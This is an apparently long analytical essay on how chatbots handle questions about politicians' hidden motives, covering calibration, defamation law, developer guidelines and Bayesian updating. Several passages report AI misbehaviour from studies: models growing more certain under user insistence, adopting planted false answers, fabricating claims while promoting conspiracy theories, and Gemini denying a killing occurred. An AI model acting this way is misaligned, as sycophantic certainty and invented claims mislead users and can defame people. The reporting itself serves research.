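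When users disclosed nothing about their mental health, the average rose from 3.8% to 17.7%. It reached 20.0% for users who had described symptoms of depression and 23.4% for those who had described symptoms of social anxiety. A model can raise its score by being more reassuring without being any more certain, so these figures are not levels of certainty. The results for users who disclosed nothing show reassurance and certainty separately.

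| Request | Certainty-weighted score | Offered as possible | Favoured | Highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the explanations | 3.8% | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| "What do you think?" | 16.4% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| Asked again, still unsettled | 9.7% | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Asked again, needs a clear answer | 17.7% | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Most of the rise came at the second request, when the user asked for an opinion instead of a list, so some of it is what the user wanted. Between the second and fourth requests, the score hardly rose, and the share of explanations that the models favoured or stated with high certainty fell from 46% to 39%. Highly certain explanations became more common, but almost all of that increase came from two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron-3-Super. Repetition therefore had a much weaker effect than the rise from 3.8% to 17.7% suggests.

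In the final request, the user says they need a clear answer, so a model that gives one may only be following instructions. To check this, Fong and colleagues also made the request on its own, with no earlier conversation. The models were more certain and more favourable to the narrator after a conversation than without one, so the request's wording can't be the whole explanation. The user's persistence might have made the difference, but so might the model's own earlier answers, because a model that has already chosen an explanation may keep building on it.

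### A date for the war

In February 2026, The Jerusalem Post (2026) asked four chatbots for the exact day the United States would attack Iran, then pressed them to be more precise. Claude refused at first and again when pressed, but later gave odds of 40–45% for its most likely scenario, a limited strike, and finally named 7 or 8 March. Gemini first listed diplomatic events that might trigger an attack and ended with a window from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March. ChatGPT answered 1 March, then 3 March. Grok answered 28 February both times, with more caveats the second time.

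The newspaper concluded that the answers became more specific as it pushed harder, though the situation itself had not become clearer. That describes Claude and Gemini well, but ChatGPT only changed its date and Grok kept its original one. The exercise also wasn't a controlled experiment, since some of the later answers came from slower research modes, which may have found more sources.

The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and people online celebrated Grok's prediction. In a follow-up, The Jerusalem Post argued that the match did not validate Grok's reasoning. The four chatbots' predictions together covered eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March, so an attack on almost any of those days would have matched at least one of them.

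One correct forecast also can't show whether Grok was well calibrated. The newspaper reported no probability for Grok's date. Grok could have been well calibrated in giving it a 10% chance or recklessly overconfident in giving it 95%, and the attack could have happened on that date in either case. It would take a long series of such forecasts to distinguish these cases. According to an Israeli official, planners had chosen the date weeks earlier, so the answer already existed, but no chatbot had access to it. Chatbots often have no access to a president's motive either, and unlike the date, it may never become public.

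### Closure without flattery

Several results suggest that sycophancy is only part of the reason chatbots settle on one explanation too soon. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took factual questions that four recent models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. In another test, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, so there was no user approval to win. The user's false belief still influenced the models about as much as before.

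An unsupported claim still swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But much of what looks like flattery may be a general readiness to accept whatever is in the conversation. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, propose calling this complacency, because sycophancy implies a wish for favour that they say models lack. They offer no new data, but their description fits these results.

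Sycophancy is one of several causes of interpretive closure. Yuan and colleagues' models sometimes settled on an innocent explanation even though the user was suspicious, and MentalLoom's models began to favour explanations as soon as somebody asked the models what they thought. On the evening of the border closure, a chatbot might settle on an electoral motive because an anonymous aide suggested it in an article, even if the user had no opinion.

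### The opposite fault

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small models abandoned a correct answer under pressure alone, and how often they corrected a wrong one after seeing good evidence. They then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of factual claims, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by about 50. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar problem in older models, which accepted only 27–47% of users' valid corrections after training on examples of resisting sycophancy.

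Larger models can have the same weakness. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus probably often failed to change its answer when it had good reason to.

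In a question about motives, the equivalent fault is to contradict any user who sounds suspicious. A chatbot might tell the president's opponents that he was sincere and warn his supporters about the polls, much as Kimi-K2.5 moved away from whatever opinion it was given. The user's politics would still determine the answer, even if the chatbot seemed independent. Contradicting suspicious users would also have misled anyone who asked about Watergate in the first week and was right to be suspicious.

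A challenge can even be useful. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to small models that had answered multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-4B could write only a very short reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. When it could write a long reply, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. It had started with 66% of its answers right, so its accuracy rose by about 5.7 points.

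The user had supplied no evidence, so the improvement came from the model checking its own work. A chatbot challenged about the president can likewise check whether it misread a date or ignored a source. But while the model in Lee's experiment could often work out the answers, there may be too little evidence to establish a motive, and more reasoning can't supply a missing memo.

### What may change the estimate

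These findings support revising the estimate in response to new evidence but not to insistence. A message should count towards an electoral motive only if the user would be more likely to send it when that motive was real. Suppose 80% of the president's opponents would insist on an electoral motive if he had one, and 76% would insist on it if he did not. One such message should raise a probability of 40% to about 41%. A second message from the same user should add even less, because someone who has insisted once will probably do so again whatever the president's motive was.

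Users sometimes supply evidence, and a suspicious tone doesn't make it worthless. They may link to the signed order or point out that the chatbot has reversed the dates, and the chatbot can check both. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, models corrected their mistakes less often when the same information appeared as the user's own claim instead of as a reference note. Some caution makes sense when nobody can verify the claim, but once the chatbot has read the order, it no longer matters who sent the link.

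A good argument can also be a reason to change the answer, even without a new fact. For example, a user might ask why an order meant to stop smugglers exempted lorries, a detail that the chatbot had read but not considered.

First-hand testimony is harder to judge. Suppose a lorry driver writes that soldiers were putting up barriers at the crossing two days before the police report. The driver may be right, mistaken or lying, and the chatbot usually can't tell which. It can still say that it has found no confirmation, but that if the account is true, the report probably didn't prompt the closure. The driver's account deserves more weight than a user's third demand for the truth, but less than a dated photograph that others have verified.

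A user is also entitled to ask for a plainer answer. Suppose the chatbot has listed four possible motives and given the election a 45% chance. If the user then says "just tell me what you think," the chatbot can name the election as the most likely motive but should still put its chance at 45%.

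## Should a model estimate a motive or only report what others say?

A chatbot that gives an electoral motive a 45% chance has made its own judgement about why a living person acted. It could instead have declined to answer, repeated what the president's office and its critics say, or listed the possible motives without choosing between them. These four policies might produce the following replies on the first evening.

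| Policy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Decline | "It is too early to know why the president closed the crossing." |
| Attribute | "The president's office says a smuggling gang was using the crossing. The opposition says the president wants votes." |
| List | "The president may have wanted to stop smugglers, win votes or put pressure on the neighbouring country." |
| Rank | "The likeliest main motive is winning votes, at about 45%, followed by stopping smugglers at about 30%." |

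### Waiting for the facts

The best argument for declining to estimate a motive is that early guesses can ruin people. In July 1996, a bomb exploded in a park during the Atlanta Olympics. Richard Jewell, a security guard, had found the bag containing it and helped to move people away. Three days later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the FBI suspected Jewell of planting the bomb. Although nobody had established that he did it, the newspaper also suggested a motive, writing that he fitted the profile of a frustrated would-be policeman who wanted to be a hero. The authorities cleared him about three months later, and another man, Eric Rudolph, pleaded guilty in 2005.

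Calibration does not protect people who are wrongly accused. If a perfectly calibrated model names 100 people as culprits, each with 70% confidence, about 30 of them will be innocent. The 70% may fairly summarise the evidence for readers, but those 30 people have to live with the accusation, and their neighbours and employers may remember that they were named but forget the probability.

If a chatbot waits for a motive to be established, it may never answer. In October 2017, a gunman killed dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas. More than a year later, FBI behavioural analysts reported that they had found no single or clear motive, so the chatbot would still be declining to discuss the attack today. Yet the analysts had learned a good deal about the gunman's life and found no sign that he had acted for an ideology, a finding that is useful to anyone who has heard rumours that he did.

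Declining to answer also has political effects. By the evening of the closure, the president's office has given its explanation, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss it leaves that explanation unexamined. Some users who get no answer will turn to social media, where speculation can grow quickly, as it did after Microsoft's outage. Declining makes most sense in cases like Jewell's, when nobody has established who acted and the suspect is a private person, and much less sense when a president has signed an order and has a staff to defend it.

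### Repeating what others say

A chatbot can usually check whether the president's office cited smuggling as its reason, but not whether that was the real motive. If it reports only attributed claims, every sentence can be correct even if nobody ever learns the motive. Attribution also leaves accusations to people who can be held accountable for them, such as an opposition leader whom reporters can question and the president can sue.

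Accurate reports of what people claim can still leave a false impression. The Atlanta newspaper was right that the FBI suspected Jewell, but he was innocent. In February 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed to have a list of communists working in the State Department. Reporters quoted him accurately, as journalistic convention required, and so spread accusations they could not confirm. A chatbot that writes "the opposition says the president wants votes" also spreads an unconfirmed accusation unless it tells the user what evidence the opposition has offered.

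A chatbot that only reports what others say favours whoever makes the most statements. The president has a press office and the families who live beside the crossing don't, so the chatbot will repeat more of the president's claims. Choosing whom to quote is also a judgement, and the user can't see the reasons for it. Someone who asks why the president "really" closed the crossing has probably already heard the stated reason.

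### Listing explanations without ranking them

An unranked list can include explanations that nobody has put forward in public, such as a general order on customs inspections that went wrong. Seeing several accounts also works against interpretive closure for the user. The list doesn't require the model to weigh evidence about motives, which is an advantage when there is little to show that models do this well.

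The main objection to only reporting what others say is that it can create false balance. When a chatbot lists a well-supported explanation beside a far-fetched one without indicating the difference, readers may think they are equally good. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented this problem in American reporting on climate change. They estimated that 53% of articles on global warming in four leading newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. The comparison with motives is imperfect, since there is no body of experts on the president's mind, and the evidence may really be close to balanced on the first evening. But an unranked list would not show readers if the evidence had come to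 favor one explanation by the third day.

A list can also suggest probabilities without stating any, perhaps unintentionally, because the way it groups explanations can affect how likely they seem. Suppose a chatbot offers five explanations: stopping smugglers, winning votes, distracting people from a scandal, rewarding a donor and punishing a disloyal province. A reader who treats them as equally likely will put the chance of a hidden political motive at 80%. If the chatbot had combined the last four as "political advantage", the same reader would have put it at 50%.

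### Ranking them with probabilities

Of the four policies, only ranking tells the user which motive is most likely. It also makes the model's judgement explicit, so the user can dispute it and others can check it later. A list conveys its author's opinion through the order and wording of its items, which are much harder to dispute.

Some users need an estimate of the motive to make a decision. If a president closed a border crossing to win votes, it may reopen after the election, but if the aim was to stop smugglers, it may stay closed for a year. Suppose a haulage company can pay $10,000 for an alternative route that will save it $25,000 if the crossing stays closed. It should pay if the chance of the crossing staying closed is above 40%. If the model declines to answer, quotes both sides or lists five motives, the company can't tell whether the chance is above 40%. Many users have no such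 decision to make, and a useless answer harms them less.

The objection to estimating is that a probability is only as good as the model's calibration, and an error does more harm when more people use the model. If a thousand columnists guess at the president's motive independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, about 700 will be right, and a reader can learn a lot from how they divide. If a million people ask one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that it tells all of them the wrong thing, with no disagreement to warn them. The difference is smaller in practice because columnists copy each other and chatbots vary their answers, but people who rely on one widely used model are still more likely to be misled in the same way than people who read a varied press.

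Ranking motives also means that the model itself accuses someone. "The president probably invented the smugglers" is a charge of dishonesty against an identifiable person, even with a 60% probability attached. Journalists have argued for years about when they may make such a charge.

### The word "lie"

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. A newspaper that calls a false statement a lie is therefore making a claim about the speaker's mind, as a chatbot does when it calls the smuggling story a pretext.

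In September 2016, The New York Times used the word "lie" in a headline about Donald Trump's long-running claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. The paper's editor, Dean Baquet, defended the word because Trump had repeated the claim for years. In January 2017, Gerard Baker, then editor of The Wall Street Journal, argued against using the word because it implies "a deliberate intent to mislead". He preferred to report the claim, set out the facts and let readers decide. The same month, the NPR reporter Mary Louise Kelly explained that she could not say what Trump intended because she could not see inside his head.

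Glenn Kessler, who wrote The Washington Post's fact-checking column, avoided the word "lie" until August 2018. By then Trump's former lawyer had pleaded guilty to crimes involving payments to two women, and a recording had emerged in which he and Trump discussed one of the payments. Kessler concluded that Trump had lied when he earlier denied knowing about them. The fact-checking site PolitiFact was less strict. It named Obama's promise that Americans who liked their health insurance plans could keep them its 2013 "Lie of the Year". A promise can prove false even if the speaker meant it, so a check of the facts could not justify calling it a lie.

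Kessler's standard is the most useful for a chatbot because it requires evidence of what the speaker knew. Baquet's argument from repetition is weaker, since some people keep repeating a falsehood because they don't believe the corrections. When a chatbot has no recording or memo, it can still report the facts that bear on the charge. It might write that the president's office cited a police report, that the report mentions no gang, and that the interior minister had received it two days before the closure. Readers can then see the evidence of a lie without the chatbot calling anyone a liar. But a chatbot should call a proven lie a lie, because "misstatement" describes it inaccurately.

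### What defamation law allows

Courts care more about whether a writer invented facts than whether the writer guessed at a motive. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an American public official who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that labeling a statement as opinion does not automatically protect it, because "in my opinion he is a liar" can imply that the writer knows damaging facts. But in *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993), a federal appeals court held that people may speculate about someone's motives from the known facts, as long as it is clear that they are speculating.

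English judges have reached a similar result. The journalist Tom Bower suggested in a newspaper that Richard Branson had bid to run the National Lottery out of revenge, and Branson sued. In 2001 the Court of Appeal treated the remark as comment rather than fact, which made it easier to defend. On this reasoning, a chatbot that infers from the date of the order that the president wanted votes is easier to defend than one that invents a campaign memo.

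The best-known claims against AI companies concern invented events. A journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The judge found that the journalist, who knew of ChatGPT's warnings about errors and soon established that the story was false, could not reasonably have taken it as fact. The judge also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss to himself. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google the same year over an AI summary stating that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Unlike Walters, who showed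 no loss, the company alleged that it had lost customers because of the summary.

A chatbot has no knowledge or recklessness in the legal sense, so a court that applies the *Sullivan* test has to look for them among the company's staff. The test works better for a newspaper article, which an editor has read, than for an answer that nobody at the company saw. The law is also a poor measure of harm, because governments cannot sue for defamation in either country and many private people cannot afford to. Jewell died before his case against the Atlanta newspaper ended. In 2011 a Georgia appeals court ruled for the newspaper because its articles had been substantially true when it published them.

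### How far a chatbot can move people

The harm or good an answer does depends partly on whether it changes minds. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They questioned American adults 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and 6 to 8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The public knew almost nothing about the first gunman's motive, and somewhat more in Kirk's case because there were cryptic messages to study. Officials claimed that left-wing ideology had "deeply indoctrinated" the suspect in Kirk's killing, but did not present direct evidence.

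Participants first described in their own words what they thought was behind the attack. A model summarised each account, and participants rated their confidence in the summary from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to discuss the attack with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and the last quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. The analysis covers participants whose accounts a model had classified as conspiratorial or possibly so, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

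People who discussed the attack lost 7.0 points of confidence in their theory in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, relative to people who discussed pets. Relative to people who read the list, they lost 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list alone seems to have lowered confidence by only about a point. Belief in a cover-up and in "hidden or undisclosed factors" also fell by 7 to 8 points relative to the pet group. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. Average belief across the conspiracy questions started at about 64, so a typical participant still leaned towards a conspiracy afterwards.

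Gemini argued differently when little was known. The researchers had another model classify its sentences and compared them with those in earlier conversations about long-established conspiracy theories. After the attempt on Trump, the share of sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in those conversations. Appeals to caution were 7.2 points more common, appeals to credible sources 6.2 points and open questions 5.2 points. After Kirk's killing, when more facts were available, Gemini's arguments were much like those about the older theories, except that it wrote more about the harm that conspiracy theories do. In the Kirk experiment, trust in the official explanation rose by about 5 points compared with the pet group. It did not clearly change in the Trump experiment, perhaps because there was hardly an official explanation to trust.

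The follow-ups gave mixed results. A second attempt on Trump came two months after the first, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about it. Those who had discussed the first attempt with Gemini had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 returning believers about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

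The researchers told Gemini to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing in conspiracy theories" about the attack and measured whether belief fell, so the results don't show whether chatbots make people's beliefs about breaking events more accurate. A fall in belief that Trump staged the attack was probably an improvement. It is much less clear that a fall in belief in "hidden or undisclosed factors" was one, because a week after the attack, with no known motive and an inquiry into the security failures under way, the authorities almost certainly had not disclosed all the facts. In 34 conversations, Gemini even denied that anyone had murdered Kirk, although excluding these conversations barely changed the immediate results.

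Costello and colleagues point out that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies. They hope that a model would fail to persuade people to disbelieve a real plot, at least where evidence of it is available. Early in an event that evidence is often unavailable, and a model with the same instructions might have talked people out of their correct suspicions about Watergate.

Models can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026 by some of the same researchers and others, reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The instructions allowed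 the models to make things up in every row except the third.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Participants in the first two experiments rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, so a company that trains on users' approval could not count on users to penalise a model for promoting such theories.

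The third row matters most for a chatbot that only reports what others say. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the clearly false share of its pro-conspiracy claims from 22.8% to 5.9% and removed about two-thirds of the effect on belief. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. The rest of the effect remained, apparently because the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A chatbot could mislead people about the president in the same way by accurately reporting the polls, the election date and the opposition's accusation but omitting the police report.

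In these experiments, a second conversation correcting the false claims made by the GPT-4o model without safeguards lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the researchers still had access to their participants, while a company whose chatbot has misjudged the president's motive would have to reach users who ended the conversation days ago.

Both studies tested models that were told to push people in a chosen direction during a fairly long conversation. A short answer from a model without such instructions may change people's views much less. Also, about 91% of the theories in the second study were false according to the researchers' automated fact-check, whereas suspicions about politicians' motives are sometimes right. The results are therefore a reason not to make a model push people towards suspicion or reassurance. They aren't a reason to prefer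 quoting others or listing explanations over ranking the explanations, since a slanted selection of quotations or explanations can also persuade people.

### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current edition, which is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Objectivity remains a strong default. The Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) says that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user prefers.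 The model should therefore not tell the president's opponents and supporters different things about the motive for the closure.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The earlier edition, OpenAI (2025), is more explicit about the choice between the four policies. In it, OpenAI rejected silence on the grounds that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". It told models to describe the significant views on a disputed matter and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, so it did not favour an unranked list when the evidence was uneven. It also told them to express uncertainty in ordinary words and avoid percentages unless asked, so the resulting ranking would be in words by default. OpenAI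 removed much of its detailed guidance on style in October 2026, so the rule about percentages is a guide to the company's thinking but may no longer apply.

Two other parts of the 2025 edition work badly for questions about motives. One ranked the possible outcomes of an answer from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. OpenAI attached no numbers to these, but suppose a hedged right answer is worth 1 point, no answer 0, and a hedged wrong answer −1. Naming one motive with a hedge is then better than not answering only if that motive's probability is above 50%. Under this scoring, the model should not name an electoral motive at 45%, even if the next most likely motive is at 20%. Giving a probability for each motive avoids this problem because the answer no longer depends on a single guess.

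The other told models to present their opinions as subjective when users ask for a "take". That is sensible for ice cream flavours, but a president's motive is a matter of fact, even if nobody can establish it. Calling the answer subjective could let the model give one without evidence.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, give balanced information, use neutral words and generally not volunteer opinions on contentious political issues. Part of the reason is that a model that talks to so many people could influence society far more than any one person with the same opinions. This reticence is meant mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, which includes most questions about hidden motives.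 On its own, the reticence would favour attributing claims about motives to others or listing possible motives without ranking them.

But the constitution also says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should not give vague answers to avoid controversy. It warns against false balance as well. If the evidence clearly favours one motive, Claude should therefore say so, which amounts to ranking the motives. The constitution doesn't require numerical probabilities. It leaves Claude to decide when the evidence is no longer ambiguous, which is the hardest part of answering a question about the president's motive.

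President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for the models that US federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes giving accurate facts and acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these conditions into their contracts.

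The order doesn't choose between the four policies. Its condition on uncertainty counts against stating a hidden motive as fact, and its requirement of truthful analysis is hard to reconcile with refusing every question about motives. A ranking of possible motives with probabilities would be acceptable if the model applied the same standards to both parties. But the officials who judge whether a model is neutral work for the people whose motives are in question, as does an official who asks it why the administration made a decision. This would be true under any party, and it gives a company that wants the contract an incentive to have its model repeat the stated reason rather than give an honest estimate.

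OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of the models' present behaviour. It also acknowledges that training can teach something different from what the company intended. A rule requiring honesty about uncertainty is easy to write, but applying it to a motive also requires an answer that is specific enough to be useful and can still be defended after the next day's news.

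## What would a calibrated answer look like?

Suppose a president fires the head of the national statistics office, citing overspending, three days before the office is due to publish inflation figures. A user asks a chatbot why the president really did it. If the chatbot ranks the possible motives instead of declining to answer or only quoting others, it has to give each one a probability and revise it as news arrives.

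In this invented case there are four candidates for the main motive:

- **Overspending.** The stated reason is the true one.
- **The figures.** The president wanted influence over the inflation figures, whether to change them, delay them or soften their presentation.
- **An ally.** The president wanted to give the post to someone from their own faction.
- **Something else,** such as a private quarrel.

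The chatbot starts by giving these motives starting probabilities, or priors, of 30%, 25%, 35% and 10%. These priors already reflect the dismissal, its timing and the president's explanation, so the chatbot must not count the suspicious timing again later as new evidence.

### Updating on an audit and a postponement

The next day, a newspaper reveals that auditors had begun examining the office's spending two months before the dismissal. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each motive:

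P(motive | evidence) = P(evidence | motive) × P(motive) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". The chatbot estimates how probable the audit would be if each motive were true, multiplies that probability by the motive's prior, and divides each result by the total so that the results add up to 100%.

Suppose such an audit had a 60% chance of happening if the president's main concern was overspending, and a 20% chance under each of the other motives, since auditors also examine well-run offices. Multiplying each motive's initial probability by the chance of an audit gives 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 for overspending, 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for the figures, 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 for an ally and 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 for something else. These total 0.32, so the probability that overspending was the main concern rises from 30% to 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 56%. The other three probabilities shrink in proportion because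 the audit was equally probable under each.

A day later, the government postpones the inflation figures. A delay is much more probable if the president wanted to influence them, so the chatbot repeats the calculation, using the probabilities after the audit as its priors.

| Main motive | Prior | Chance of the audit | After the audit | Chance of the postponement | After the postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
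| Overspending | 30% | 60% | 56% | 10% | 30% |
| The figures | 25% | 20% | 16% | 60% | 50% |
| An ally | 35% | 20% | 22% | 15% | 17% |
| Something else | 10% | 20% | 6% | 10% | 3% |

The leading explanation has changed twice in three days, although the chatbot made no mistake. Each day, its answer followed from its assumptions and the available evidence.

Another observer, who thinks this president often rewards allies and rarely interferes with official statistics, might start with 10% for the figures and 50% for an ally but agree with the chatbot about everything else. After the same two pieces of news, this observer would give overspending 38%, an ally 32%, the figures 26% and something else 4%.

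Both sets of priors are defensible, and nothing published in the first three days shows which is better. The user therefore needs to know that a reasonable change in the priors would halve the 50% estimate and make a different motive the most likely. The chatbot should report the likelihood of the figures motive, which is 50%, separately from its analytic confidence in that number, which is low.

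Stronger evidence would raise the confidence as well as the likelihood. Suppose a reporter obtains a genuine memo in which the president asks aides to replace the head "before those numbers come out", and such a memo is 100 times as probable under the figures motive as under any other. The chatbot would then give that motive a probability of 99% and the other observer would give it 97%, so it would hardly matter whose priors were better.

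### Where do the numbers come from?

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman show how to apply this reasoning to single political events. They suggest that researchers can try to choose priors that reflect everything they already know, give every explanation the same prior, or repeat the calculation with several sets of priors to see how much the conclusion changes. Researchers can also report only how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, and let readers supply their own priors.

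The last option suits a chatbot whose users disagree about the president. The postponement favours the figures motive over overspending by six to one, and the audit favours overspending by three to one. Together they favour the figures motive by two to one, whatever a user believed beforehand. That is weak evidence compared with the ratio of about 1,000 to one at which Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive.

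To estimate how probable the evidence is under a motive, they advise imagining that the motive is the true one and asking how surprising the evidence would be. If the president wanted to control the figures, an audit two months before the dismissal might not be surprising, since the president could have been planning the dismissal and needed an excuse. Raising the chance of an audit under that motive from 20% to 40% would raise the motive's final probability from 50% to 66%. Finding out who ordered the audit is therefore one of the most useful things a reporter could do.

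Fairfield and Charman apply the same test to testimony. If a former official tells a newspaper that the president was furious about a draft of the figures, the evidence is only that the official said so. Someone who resents the dismissal might say that whether or not it was true.

"Something else" is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can say how probable an audit would be under an unspecified motive, so the 20% in the table is little more than a placeholder. If a specific new explanation turns up, for example that the head was about to join an opposition party, the chatbot should add it to the list, choose new priors and redo the calculation.

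Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". The numbers are still useful because they show where people disagree. The chatbot and the other observer differ about how often this president interferes with statistics, and they could look into that together.

Current models can do the arithmetic if someone gives them the inputs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and told models exactly how probable each experimental result was for each class. Models that had to answer immediately strayed far from Bayes' rule, but models that could reason first came very close to the correct probabilities. Models often contradicted themselves when asked for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the basic rules of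 probability in only 10% of cases when asked in a single conversation. A chatbot should therefore estimate the probabilities of all four motives together instead of answering "was it the figures?" in one conversation and "was it overspending?" in another.

It is less clear that a chatbot should get its answer by multiplying numbers it made up. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared two ways of updating forecasts on 80 questions. In one, a model read each search result and revised its probability directly. In the other, a model rated how typical each result would be under each outcome, and a formula combined the ratings. On an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50, direct revision scored 70.4 and the best version of the formula scored 65.7. The questions had yes-or-no answers that later became known, so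 the result may not apply to motives. But it suggests using Bayes' rule mainly to check a model's estimate. If the estimate moves from 56% to 5% after the postponement, the calculation shows that the model has overreacted or relied on an unstated assumption.

### Overlapping evidence and combined motives

An easy mistake with Bayes' rule is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the chatbot finds three articles about the postponement, all based on one government notice. The second and third articles contain nothing new, so the chatbot should update only once, which raises the probability of the figures motive to 50%. If it updates once for each article, the probability rises to 96%.

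One fact can also change how probable another is. The table assumes that a postponement has a 10% chance if the president's concern was overspending. But by then the chatbot already has the information that auditors are in the building, and an audit might take up the staff who prepare the figures. If that raises the chance of a postponement to 30%, the final probabilities are 56% for overspending and 31% for the figures, so the postponement no longer changes which motive is most probable. Fairfield and Charman insist on assessing how probable the new evidence is given both the motive and everything already known.

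Murphy found that shrinking the effect of each new search result helped. In the best version of the formula, evidence that favoured one outcome by six to one counted as slightly less than two to one. Murphy chose the amount of shrinkage using the same 80 questions, so that amount isn't a general rule, but evidence that reaches a chatbot through a news search probably overlaps at least as much.

Motives can also overlap, but asking only about the main one solves most of the problem. Fairfield and Charman show how to be more exact, using the example of presidents who break their promises to protect domestic industry and whose motive may be to serve voters, to enrich themselves, or both. They divide the possibilities into five, from predominantly serving voters, through an equal mixture, to predominantly self-enrichment. It is hard to say where "mostly" ends and "predominantly" begins.

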